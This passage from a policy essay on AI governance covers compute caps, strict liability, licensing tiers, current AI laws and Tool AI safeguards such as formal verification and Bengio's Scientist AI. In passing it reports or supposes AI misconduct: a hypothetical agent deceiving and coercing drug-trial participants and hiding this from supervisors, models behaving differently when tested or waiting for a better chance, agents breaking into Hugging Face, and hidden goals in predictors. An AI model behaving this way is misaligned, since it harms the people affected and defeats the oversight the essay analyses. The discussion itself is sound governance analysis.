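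Auditors could check who made a decision more easily than they could measure how much AI contributed to the code. A law could require a named person to approve each large training run and each change to the training method, after seeing the evidence behind it. AI could then write any amount of code, but a company that let an agent start a large run on its own would clearly break the law. But a signature would prove little if the work moved too quickly for the approver to understand it, so regulators would have to test whether approvers could explain what they had approved.

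Governments might also slow self-improvement instead of banning it. In July 2026, researchers from the group behind *AI 2027*, a widely read essay on the future of AI, proposed to slow the research timeline, force more transparency from AI companies and spread power across more companies and countries. One of them, Thomas Larsen, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take many years, perhaps a decade or so. Some AI-led research could continue under this approach, but somebody would have to measure its speed. Developers have begun to accept a role for government. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* lists progress in recursive self-improvement, along with cyberattacks and loss of control, among the severe risks that a US federal framework should address. Reducing a risk is a much looser requirement than banning an activity, so OpenAI's position is still less strict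 than ControlAI's or the one in Aguirre's footnote.

### Using both kinds of rule

The case for relying on caps is that they place the fewest demands on everyone. A regulator needs no theory of intelligence and no access to private conversations, and can act before a dangerous system exists. Only a few companies have to change what they do. These lighter demands matter because governments may adopt a crude rule or none at all, and Aguirre's plan already requires a lot of them. A cap also limits the resources for self-improvement, since an AI that has found a better design still needs chips to train it.

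Bans on properties target what people fear more directly than compute caps do. An efficient system that improves itself and escapes its developer's control is dangerous even at 10²⁵ FLOP, while a harmless system doesn't become dangerous just by using 10²⁷. For someone who expects rapid algorithmic progress, this is a decisive objection to relying on caps alone. Scher and colleagues restrict research for the same reason. They argue that capability comes from both compute and algorithms, so it can keep growing through whichever one a government leaves unrestricted.

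The two kinds of rule can also make up for each other's weaknesses. Compute records would give inspectors a short list of companies that could run a large automated research programme. A ban on self-improvement would give them grounds to examine those companies' methods, staff and approvals, which the records don't show. Aguirre could easily add this ban to his plan by applying it to the chip clusters that already have to report, those above 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Inspectors could check whether any system there was starting training runs without a person's approval, and wouldn't need to visit every software company that uses a chatbot.

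Such a rule would miss a small group with an unusually efficient method. Scher and colleagues' limits on research would cover that group, but they would also affect thousands of scientists whose work may never lead to anything dangerous. Whether the limits are reasonable depends mainly on how soon a few dozen chips could be enough to build a dangerous system. If that is decades away, reporting and inspection at large sites would cover most of the danger for a long time. If one more advance as large as the Transformer could bring it close, a government that waited for evidence would probably be too late to restrict the research.

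## Strict liability and licensing by risk tier

For systems under the compute caps, Aguirre relies on legal liability and licensing. He wants the liability rules first. Courts can already hold companies liable for damage they cause, so a legislature could raise the standard for the riskiest systems at once, while a licensing agency would need time to write detailed rules.

### Liability without fault

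In most American injury cases, the claimant has to prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care (negligence) and that this failure caused the harm. Under strict liability, the claimant doesn't have to prove carelessness. One form covers "abnormally dangerous" activities, which are uncommon and can cause great harm to others even when done carefully. Blasting with dynamite is a standard example, and the law treats keeping a pet tiger in much the same way. Aguirre cites the transport of explosives, poisons, infectious agents and radioactive waste as a precedent.

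The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, uses a car accident to show what negligence law leaves out. If he runs somebody over in his SUV, a court asks whether he was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether he needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the danger to other people. He expects courts to treat AI the same way. If a company runs the usual safety tests and a criminal then gets around the safeguards to run a massive scam, the company would probably not be liable, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were weak. In negligence cases, courts examine how carefully a company built its model and mostly ignore whether it should have built the model at all. Aguirre wants companies to ask that second question, so strict liability suits his purpose.

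The doctrine doesn't fit AI perfectly. Driving is dangerous but escapes strict liability partly because nearly everybody does it, and using chatbots is now common too. Aguirre avoids this difficulty by asking legislatures to declare advanced AI abnormally dangerous instead of waiting for courts to decide, and by applying the rule to the companies that create and host the systems, not to their users. Very few companies train frontier models, so at least that activity is uncommon.

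Joint-and-several liability lets victims collect their full damages from any company that shares responsibility for the harm. Suppose an AI agent causes $30 million of damage, and a court finds the model's developer 60% responsible, the company that sold the agent 30% and the cloud company that hosted it 10%. If each owed only its own share and the seller had gone bankrupt, the victims would lose $9 million. Under joint-and-several liability, they could collect all $30 million from either of the other two, and the companies would settle the shares among themselves. The cloud company might then pay far more than its $3 million share, so it has good reason to check what it hosts.

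### Who would pay and who would be exempt

An appendix to *Keep the Future Human* proposes strict, joint-and-several liability for any harm done by a highly general, capable and autonomous system, including through its outputs and actions. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, and the worst cases could bring criminal penalties. Aguirre considers this necessary because lawsuits take years and are likely to end in fines that hardly matter to such large companies. He also wants the law to specify when a judge may order a company to stop training or running a system that endangers the public.

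The personal liability is too narrow to support his argument. He hopes companies will avoid full AGI because "their own leadership are the parties at risk". But strict liability applies to the company, and its leaders would be personally liable only for gross negligence or worse. A chief executive who commissions safety tests, keeps records and follows legal advice is unlikely to be found grossly negligent, even if the model later causes a disaster.

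Five safe harbors would return a company to ordinary fault-based liability:

- **Low compute.** The company trained and runs the system at least ten times below the caps, so at no more than 10²⁶ FLOP and 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.
- **Weak.** The system performs roughly below human expert level at its intended tasks.
- **Narrow.** It has a fixed and quite limited range of tasks, for which its developers specifically designed and trained it.
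- **Passive.** Even after modest modification, it can do very little without direct human involvement and control.
- **Guaranteed safe.** Its safety is provable, or a risk analysis finds a negligible level of expected harm.

Aguirre joins the items with "and/or", so any one of them is apparently enough. For four of them, the developer would submit a safety case to an agency or an accredited auditor for approval. For low compute, credible estimates of training compute and top speed would be enough, so this is the easiest exemption to claim. Better algorithms will also weaken it the most, because it doesn't depend on what the system can do.

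Once licensing rules exist, following them would become a safe harbor, and a company with an approved AGI would again be subject to negligence law. That gives up one of the main benefits of strict liability. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, points out that reasonable care only requires a company to adopt established safety practices, whereas a company that pays for every harm also has a reason to look for better ones. Established practices may not be good enough for very capable AI, because nobody yet knows how to make it reliably safe.

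Weil's opponents worry that strict liability would hold back innovation. He replies that it would do so only where the risks exceed the benefits, and that governments can subsidise useful research directly. Aguirre needs this defence less, because he wants the rule to discourage one kind of innovation.

### Harms too large to pay for

Liability makes a company treat harm to others as a cost of its own, but only up to the amount it can pay. If p is the probability of a disaster, H the harm, and A everything the company and its insurers can pay, then

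expected payment = p × min(H, A)

where min(H, A) is the smaller of the two amounts. Suppose a company can pay at most $50 billion and takes a 0.2% risk of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The expected harm to society is $2 billion, but the company expects to pay only $100 million, a twentieth of that. A disaster ten times as large wouldn't cost it a dollar more. The possible gains are much less limited, since Aguirre describes the prize as a significant fraction of the world's $100 trillion annual output. Joint-and-several liability raises A by adding the assets of hosts and partners, which helps with a billion-dollar accident but not with the catastrophes Aguirre fears most.

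Weil accepts this problem. In his academic paper, he writes that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes too large for compensation to be feasible. He proposes punishing near misses. He imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial and can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces them and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% risk of a $1 trillion catastrophe, so it adds the expected cost, $2 billion, as punitive damages. Each participant would receive $20 million on top of the $100,000.

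The sum is right only if every deployment with this risk leads to a lawsuit. If one in ten did, the award would have to be $20 billion for the same effect. Weil makes a similar point about small accidents that give warning of large ones. Punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable amount if there are 1,000 such accidents for every uninsurable catastrophe, but only ten times that amount if there are ten.

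Warning shots do seem to happen. OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in the summer of 2026. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), none of the incidents that leading AI companies had reported by November had caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, so they were the kind of near miss for which Weil wants courts to award damages. But he also notes that an AI with a better understanding of its situation might behave well until it had a chance to do something much more ambitious. If so, near-miss damages would work worst for the most dangerous systems, where Aguirre most needs them, because those systems would produce the fewest warnings.

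American courts would also have to change how they award punitive damages. They normally do so only for malice or recklessness, and they are reluctant to award a high multiple of the victim's loss, such as the 200 in Weil's example. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that few awards much above nine times the compensation would satisfy due process. A legislature could drop the malice requirement, but it couldn't simply override this constitutional constraint. Juries would also have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that didn't happen. Weil answers that a regulator needs the same kind of estimate and has to make it before the system has failed. That is a fair reply, but a jury that chose 0.02% instead of 0.2% would award a tenth as much, and courts have no accepted method for choosing between them.

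### Insurance

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities. Before deploying a system, a company would have to convince an insurer that the system was safe enough to cover, or persuade its investors to put up the money instead. This is a good check on overconfident executives, because someone more cautious has to agree and the company pays for the risk from the first day. Aguirre's appendix has no insurance requirement, and adding one would be sensible.

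Insurers can also go bankrupt, so insurance raises the amount that can be paid out but doesn't make it unlimited. If a government required cover for a trillion-dollar disaster, every insurer might refuse to sell it, and the requirement would then amount to a ban.

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 addressed a similar problem in US nuclear power. It requires operators to buy insurance and caps their liability, so the public bears the rest of the risk. Weil rejects this model for AI because nobody can yet write rules that would make very capable AI safe. Engineers know how to make reactors safe, so regulators could enforce safety directly while the cap protected the industry.

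### Proving the cause, and harms that give nobody a claim

Strict liability removes the need to prove fault, but the victim still has to show that the AI caused the harm. Joint-and-several liability helps when several companies clearly contributed and nobody can separate their shares, but not when the victim can't show that an AI was involved, or which one.

Some harms are too indirect for courts to assign liability. In Weil's example, a company releases a model openly, which helps Chinese labs catch up, which leads OpenAI to hurry and release something harmful. The first company contributed to the harm, but nobody could plausibly sue it. Election interference and misinformation also usually give no particular person a claim. The same is true of one of the main harms in Aguirre's argument, the replacement of human workers. A worker who loses a job to a cheaper competitor generally can't sue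 the competitor, so under his scheme a company could replace millions of people without paying damages to any of them.

After a large enough catastrophe, there would be no one to sue or no functioning court to hear the case. Governments can often avoid lawsuits through sovereign immunity, and a foreign developer may have no assets that a court can reach. Weil proposes treaties under which countries would enforce each other's court judgments, though he doubts that the United States and China would agree to one.

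Aguirre is more cautious about liability. He writes that it "is not the right mechanism for preventing large-scale risk" from a new technology, and treats it as a quick measure to use until regulation takes over. Weil wants liability to be the main mechanism, with regulation filling the gaps. His case is strong for harms that a company can pay for and a court can trace, but Aguirre is mainly trying to prevent harms that are too large to pay for or too hard to trace.

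### Liability law in the United States and Europe

Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by early December 2026 (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*), so Americans harmed by AI mostly depend on state injury law. Several bills would change this. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

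A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy comes closer to Aguirre's provisions on executives and injunctions. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes criminal and civil liability for developers who didn't build in reasonable safeguards when they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack. Federal and state attorneys general could also go to court to block such companies. But "reasonable safeguards" is a fault standard, and the bill covers only hacking.

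A pending New Jersey bill would impose true strict liability on chatbot providers, making them liable for any injury to a user even if they had taken all reasonable care, according to National Law Review's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products*. The bill would cover a shop's customer-service bot as well as a frontier model, but it would not cover injuries to bystanders, who would be the main victims of a dangerous agent. Aguirre's scheme would do roughly the reverse, exempting the shop's bot and covering harm to bystanders.

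The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. The victim must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not that the company was careless. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence and can sometimes presume a defect or a causal link unless the company disproves it, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026).

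These rules would help many ordinary victims, but several features limit their effect on AGI developers. Unlike Aguirre's rule, the directive requires a defect, and it isn't obvious what counts as a defect in a system that can do almost anything. Only natural persons can claim under the directive, so a hacked company like Hugging Face couldn't. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that the directive doesn't cover lost money. It keeps a "development risks" defence, which normally protects a manufacturer if the scientific knowledge of the time couldn't have revealed the defect. Developers often discover what a model can do only after release, so they would have good reason to use this defence.

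Because the directive covers products on the market, it also leaves out much of what happens during testing. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive that might have filled some of these gaps, but withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called in October for new legislation, which one Green member wants to extend to testing and development. A leading centre-right member replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. Italian courts have been able to presume causation in AI cases since 30 September, and victims can claim directly from a company's liability insurer, according to Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework*.

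### The five licensing tiers

Aguirre's licensing scheme counts how many of the three properties a system has in strong form, and adds a top tier for compute:

| Tier | Trigger | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Depends on risk and use; possibly a safety case that national authorities approve |
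| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with the national authority | Approved safety case showing that the risk of major harm is below authorised levels, plus independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case guaranteeing that the risk stays below authorised levels, plus cybersecurity, controllability, a kill switch that nobody can remove, alignment with human values and resistance to misuse |
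| RT-4 | Above 10²⁷ FLOP in training or 10²⁰ FLOP/s in operation | Prohibited until governments agree to lift the cap | Prohibited until governments agree to lift the cap |

RT-4 is the only tier that bans systems. An AGI below both caps falls into RT-3, the demanding licence that stands in for Aguirre's prohibition on full AGI. No higher tier covers systems that far exceed human experts but stay under the caps. If better algorithms made it possible to build a superintelligence with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, it would go through the same licensing procedure as a system that only matched experts.

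Aguirre would probably answer that nobody could honestly write a safety case for a superintelligence. Officials would then have to refuse every application, including those from wealthy companies with strong political support. A one-line entry banning full AGI and superintelligence "pending international agreement", as RT-4 does for compute, would match his text better.

Nobody knows for certain how autonomous or intelligent a model will be until after training, so a company could register an RT-2 project in good faith and end up training an RT-3 system without approval. The tiers also don't match the safe harbors, because a system strong in all three properties but trained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP would need the RT-3 licence and yet could claim the exemption from strict liability.

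Every country where people can use a model at RT-2 or above would have to approve its safety case. A company can manage this for a service that it can switch off in a particular country, but a model whose weights anyone can download would effectively need approval everywhere. Aguirre wants no exemption for such models, and he wants assessors to assume that users will remove any safeguard they can.

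### Applying the tests to real systems

Aguirre supplies examples for each test, which settle most of the older cases:

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Weak | Weak | Strong | RT-1 |
| Self-driving car | Strong | Weak | Strong | RT-2 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | Weak | Strong | Weak | RT-1 |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Strong | Strong | Strong | RT-3 |

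Authorities could still ask for a safety case in AlphaFold's tier if a particular use were risky. Aguirre adds that an expert virology system should probably go into a higher tier, even if it is narrow and passive.

Oddly, the scheme would place lighter requirements on a mediocre self-driving car than on an expert one, although the mediocre car would be more likely to hit someone. A car counts as strong in intelligence only if it drives as well as an expert, so a mediocre one would be strong in autonomy alone and fall into RT-1.

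GPT-4's result on the autonomy test is the least certain, because the test also counts what somebody could "easily" make a system do. In 2023 people tried to make GPT-4 more autonomous by running it in a loop with tools. METR's time horizons are the best available measure of whether this worked. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In METR's January 2026 table, GPT-4's was about three and a half minutes, which supports Aguirre's view that it was weak in autonomy.

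By May 2026, METR put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and said its tasks couldn't reliably measure anything longer. These are mostly well-defined software tasks, and half of the attempts fail at that length, so the number doesn't mean that a model can do two days of any office job without supervision. But Aguirre's test requires only many-step tasks "and/or" complex actions that matter in the real world. Sixteen hours of independent work seems to be enough, although he gives no number and a regulator would have to choose one.

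OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a later model still, is clearly strong in generality, because Aguirre already counted GPT-4 as strong there. He counted OpenAI's o3 as strong in intelligence, so a much more capable successor should be too, though a developer could argue that expert performance in mathematics and programming isn't expert performance "across a broad range of tasks". The strongest evidence for its autonomy is OpenAI's own assessment in *Path to Astra*, which classified the model as having reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework defined that level as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human intervention, or to plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a high-level goal. A model that can do either is strong in autonomy by any reasonable reading. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, but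 Aguirre's test concerns what a system can easily be made to do.

The break-in at Hugging Face supports the same conclusion about OpenAI's agents generally. So Astra probably belongs in RT-3, or in RT-4 if its training used more than 10²⁷ FLOP.

### If systems on sale already belong in RT-3

A system can qualify for RT-3 by matching experts, but full AGI requires much more, so Astra's place in RT-3 doesn't mean that Aguirre's Gate to full AGI has opened. In March 2025 he already thought that o3 with suitable tools might be a "partial" AGI in some fields. RT-3 starts well before the point where he wants development to stop, which is a sensible safety margin.

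The tier would apply to existing products from its first day. No regulator approved the training plan for Astra, and a kill switch that nobody can remove would be hard to add to a system that customers already use. As with models already above the cap, a government would have to either order such products off the market or leave them on sale. It could also accept whatever safety cases the companies were able to write, but RT-3 would then become a formality just when it was needed for a more capable system.

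Strict liability would be easier to apply to these systems. A frontier developer couldn't call a model like Astra weak, narrow or passive, and a training run of this size uses far more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The only remaining safe harbor would be a guarantee of safety, which nobody can currently give. The companies could keep selling their products but would pay for every harm that a court could trace to them, at least up to the value of their assets. This liability is probably the most immediate effect the plan could have in late 2026.

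### How existing laws compare

Laws on frontier models already exist, and most of them also use compute to decide whom they cover:

| Law | Whom it covers | Main duties | Can it stop a system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models above 10²⁵ FLOP, for the strictest duties | Test models, reduce serious risks, report incidents | Yes, the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model in the EU |
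| California's SB 53 | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP; most duties need revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework and model reports, report serious incidents | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar compute and revenue thresholds | Similar to California's | No |
| Aguirre's RT-3 | Systems strong in all three properties | Get approval for training, prove safety before release | Yes, by refusing approval |

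The state laws mainly make companies document what they do. A developer in California must publish its approach to catastrophic risk and can face penalties for ignoring it, but it doesn't need official approval of that approach before training or releasing a model. The EU's AI Act gives regulators real power to restrict models, though mostly after they are on the market. The Commission is already investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over hacks by their agents. The Act also bans certain uses, such as social scoring. Aguirre objects that it doesn't treat AGI or superintelligence as an unacceptable risk, exempts military AI and can do little about development outside Europe.

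Two proposals in the US Congress also put documentation first. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the FRONTIER Act would cover developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, and its rules on state law concern risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model, but only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control, and the Department of Commerce would have to persuade a federal judge.

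Under Anthropic's proposal the government has to prove danger, while under RT-3 the developer has to prove safety. This difference matters more than the exact thresholds, because whoever carries the burden of proof will usually lose when nobody fully understands the system. American practice can be harsher than these bills. In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, although Congress had passed no AI law.

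A state could adopt Aguirre's liability rules without his licensing system. SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP is also the limit of his compute safe harbor, so California already has a legal definition for most of the companies that strict liability would reach. The FRONTIER Act originally restricted state laws only on transparency, audits and incident reports, which seems to leave liability to the states. Trahan, one of its sponsors, has since proposed letting stronger state laws stand in those three areas as well.

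## What Tool AI is and how it would be kept under control

A company that wants to avoid both strict liability and the RT-3 licence has to build something short of AGI. Aguirre describes the forms this Tool AI could take in *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his essay.

### The forms of Tool AI

Tool AI includes superhuman narrow systems such as AlphaFold, passive oracles, and general systems that stay near human level. Developers can also combine several models and ordinary programs into a composite system whose steps people can follow.

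Narrow systems tend to fail in unusual situations. Aguirre notes that even driving, nominally a narrow task, requires extensive knowledge of the world to do reliably. He therefore expects hybrids of general and narrow systems. A developer with a fixed compute budget could use half for general pretraining and half to train very high ability in a narrow range of tasks. The model would be superhuman in its speciality and near human level elsewhere.

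At the cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, each half would be 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about what Epoch AI estimates for all of Grok 4's training. With 2026 methods, that much general training would probably take a model well past "near human", so a developer who wanted a tool would have to stay far below the cap. The speciality also matters, because a hybrid that excels at materials science is a useful research aid, while one that excels at AI research could start the runaway that Aguirre fears.

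In a composite system, some components could be black boxes, but none would be close to AGI. A hospital, for example, might use a narrow model to read scans, a language model to summarise patient records and an ordinary program to check for drug interactions, while a doctor chooses the treatment. Aguirre wants the components to communicate in a form that people understand, even if another format would be more efficient, so that an auditor could trace a mistake to the component that made it. If the compute cap applies to outputs, the training compute of every component counts towards it, so ten separately trained models of 10²⁶ FLOP each would together reach the cap.

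### Meaningful human control

Aguirre's standard for all these systems is "meaningful human control", which means that people should be closely involved in what a system does and shouldn't delegate key decisions to it. If a system acts by itself, its developer must guarantee limits on what it can do. A guarantee consists of the probability that something will happen and a reason to believe that number.

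He doesn't say what counts as a key decision. In the hospital, choosing a treatment clearly does, but in an emergency the order in which the software reads the scans might matter as much. He also wrote in March 2025 that most AI systems already kept people at the centre. That is less true of agents that can work on a software task for 16 hours.

Self-driving cars show what a guarantee looks like. Suppose a car has a camera system and a laser scanner, and each misses one pedestrian in 10,000. If their failures are independent, the car misses a pedestrian with probability

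1/10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/100,000,000

The evidence for this number is each sensor's test record and the argument that the sensors fail independently. That argument is easy to get wrong. For example, if thick fog blinds both sensors in one encounter in a million, the real failure rate is about a hundred times higher than this number.

One method in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and others, is to multiply the failure rates of redundant parts. A simpler one is to drive a car a million miles and, if the test driver never has to intervene, conclude that it probably fails less than once in a million miles. But a car that fails once per million miles on average still has a 37% chance of completing a million miles without a failure, so it takes about three million clean miles to be 95% confident. Aviation regulators expect catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems to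 be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. Showing that by testing alone would take three billion hours, or more than 340,000 years.

Testing also relies on the future resembling the past. Human drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars as they get used to them, and a capable AI might notice that it is being tested and behave differently. Dalrymple and his co-authors want guarantees based on an explicit theory of how the system and its surroundings work, as in civil engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, while the failure rate is now below 0.4% per decade.

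### Proofs about software

Formal verification can give a much stronger reason to believe a guarantee. Somebody writes a specification, a precise statement of what a program must or must never do. A person or an AI then writes a proof that the program meets the specification for every possible input, and a small program checks each logical step. Finding a proof can take years, but checking it is quick and doesn't require trusting whoever found it.

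In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) base a safety plan on this asymmetry, since even a superintelligence can't prove a false theorem. They would use AI to discover useful algorithms and rewrite them as "proof-carrying code", programs that come with a proof that they obey their specification. Chips would run only code with such a proof. People would still write the specifications, with help from AI. Aguirre's more modest example is a program with a proof that a human can always shut it down.

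The main obstacle to verified software has been the labour of writing proofs by hand, which *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) gives as the reason such software is rare. AI can now do much of this work. *RAIN* (2026) describes an agent that completed over 90% of the proofs in one software project. The developers published the project after the release of the agent's underlying language model, so the model is unlikely to have memorised the proofs.

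Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a much larger demonstration. Working with the company Theorem, Anthropic's researchers used Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

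Mathematics has moved just as quickly. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. He published about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for proofs that computers can check. The nonprofit that develops Lean ran the checker and declared "full confidence" the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

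A successful check has limits, however. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) discusses 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October. About 45% came with Lean code, and OpenAI has since retracted three of the others because of a sign error. Lean has had a soundness bug, which can let the checker accept a false proof. Cross-checking with several independently written versions of the checker reduces the risk from bugs. AI-written Lean code also needs further tests before anyone relies on it, and nobody has yet run those tests systematically on OpenAI's papers.

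For software, the specification is the harder problem. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that proofs have become easy to produce, so the bottleneck is now choosing the right specification, model and assumptions. A proof that a mail program never writes outside its own memory rules out a common kind of attack, but the program could still send an email to the wrong person. Metz adds in *Cyber Defence* that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once people use an application.

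None of these proofs covers what a large neural network will do. In 2017 Clark Barrett and his colleagues proved properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 hidden units each. Later tools handle much bigger networks, but mostly for simple properties, such as whether tiny changes to a picture can change the label a network gives it. Frontier models have billions or trillions of parameters, and nobody knows how to write "never manipulates its user" as a formal property.

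Tegmark and Omohundro expected this difficulty. They think language models are too messy inside to verify easily, so AI would extract what a network has learned and turn it into ordinary code, which people would generally deploy instead of the network. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) illustrates the limits of such extraction: a physicist can usually program a method for steering a rocket, but not the way she recognises her mother. Much of what makes chatbots useful is probably just as hard to turn into code.

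For now, proofs can cover the software around a model. A verified wrapper could guarantee that no message leaves a company until a named person has signed it, whatever the model's weights contain. Such proofs could cover permissions and shutdown, but they couldn't show that the message was honest or that the person who signed it understood it.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Most harm happens outside the computer, so Dalrymple and his co-authors extend verification to an AI's effects on the world. Their "guaranteed safe" systems have three components. A world model predicts what the AI's output would cause, a safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier either proves that the output meets the specification or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. The AI itself can remain a black box. On a power grid, for example, an AI could propose how to reroute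 electricity, and the verifier could reject any plan that might overload a line.

The strength of the guarantee depends on the world model, which they grade by level:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None, only assumptions implicit in the training data |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator |
| 2 | A machine-learned source of causal models, tested against models that people made |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited |
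| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound simplifications of physical laws |
| 5 | None needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |

Engineers already write good models by hand for aircraft controllers. An economy is much harder to model because it includes people, and an accurate, interpretable model of human behaviour would itself be an AGI. Designers could instead allow for a range of human behaviour and require plans to be safe across all of it, but if the range is too wide, the verifier will reject nearly every plan. Even if a model learned from data forecasts well, errors in observation, memory or execution can still lead to unsafe decisions, which Yu (2026) surveys in *Towards Safe World Models*.

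Dalrymple launched a programme on these ideas, which the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that it stopped selecting teams to build specialised AI for the programme because general frontier models were improving so fast that he expected them to gain most of the necessary skills anyway. The programme now concentrates on an open-source proof toolkit and on cybersecurity. His leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for connections between systems such as power grids and air traffic control. This narrower work is more likely to produce something useful soon, but it falls far short of a guarantee about an AI acting in the wider world.

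ARIA's change of course also points to a tension in Aguirre's plan. He counts on AI to write the proofs that would keep Tool AI under control, but the best provers of 2026 are general frontier models, the kind of system he would cap. Still, proof-writing is a narrow skill and proofs can be checked automatically, so a hybrid that devotes half its compute to proofs might be able to write them while staying below the cap.

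### A predictor without goals

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, wants to build an oracle that has no goals. He and others proposed this "Scientist AI" in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), both as a research aid and as a guardrail for AI agents. That June he founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to build it. Its researchers hold that agency requires intelligence, goals and the means to act, and they try to limit the goals and means while making the system as intelligent as possible.

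Two features of the training method are intended to keep the model from acquiring goals. Developers would label most text as something a person said, so the model would learn "the author claimed X" and treat X as an open question. It would then have to explain why people lie, flatter or fear death, with less pressure to imitate them. Training would also never reward the model for what happens after people act on its answers. A chatbot rewarded for its users' approval can learn to flatter them, but a Scientist AI would get no reward for flattery.

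Ordinary software, called the scaffold, would handle any actions. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a scaffold that proposes to install a software patch. The scaffold asks the model how likely the patch is to cause harm. Bengio's team measures the extra risk as the difference between the log-odds of a serious failure with and without the patch. If the odds are 1 to 1,000 without the patch and 1 to 100 with it, the patch makes them ten times higher, and the difference is ln 10, about 2.3. The scaffold blocks the patch if this number is above a fixed threshold.

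The main result of Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, is a limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

They group randomly initialised predictors by their score on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a trillion and C were a thousand, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a billion. They argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated false answers, and that C is small because training never rewards an answer for its consequences.

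C is the weak point. Training searches for networks that are extremely rare among random ones, so it might also find networks that pursue hidden goals if doing so helped them predict well. Bengio and colleagues reply that a dangerous predictor would either reveal its planning in the explanations it has to give or make enough false predictions to lower its score. They acknowledge that this check might miss beliefs a network can't put into words.

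Their argument also leaves out deliberate misuse, honest mistakes, agents that people build on top of the predictor, and interactions between several predictors. They specify how text labelling should behave but haven't finished a method for it. LawZero has proposed experiments to test its assumptions. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that it received C$300 million from the two governments in September 2026. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check* reports that it plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, so the evidence is mostly theoretical for now. Like any oracle, a Scientist AI would count as strong in autonomy under Aguirre's test if a simple scaffold could turn it into an agent.

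### Many services instead of one agent

Eric Drexler's 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* argues that very general ability doesn't require a single general agent. In his model, Comprehensive AI Services, companies build many AI services that each do a bounded task, some of which develop new services. Together they could do nearly everything people want from a superintelligence, and none would need long-term goals of its own.

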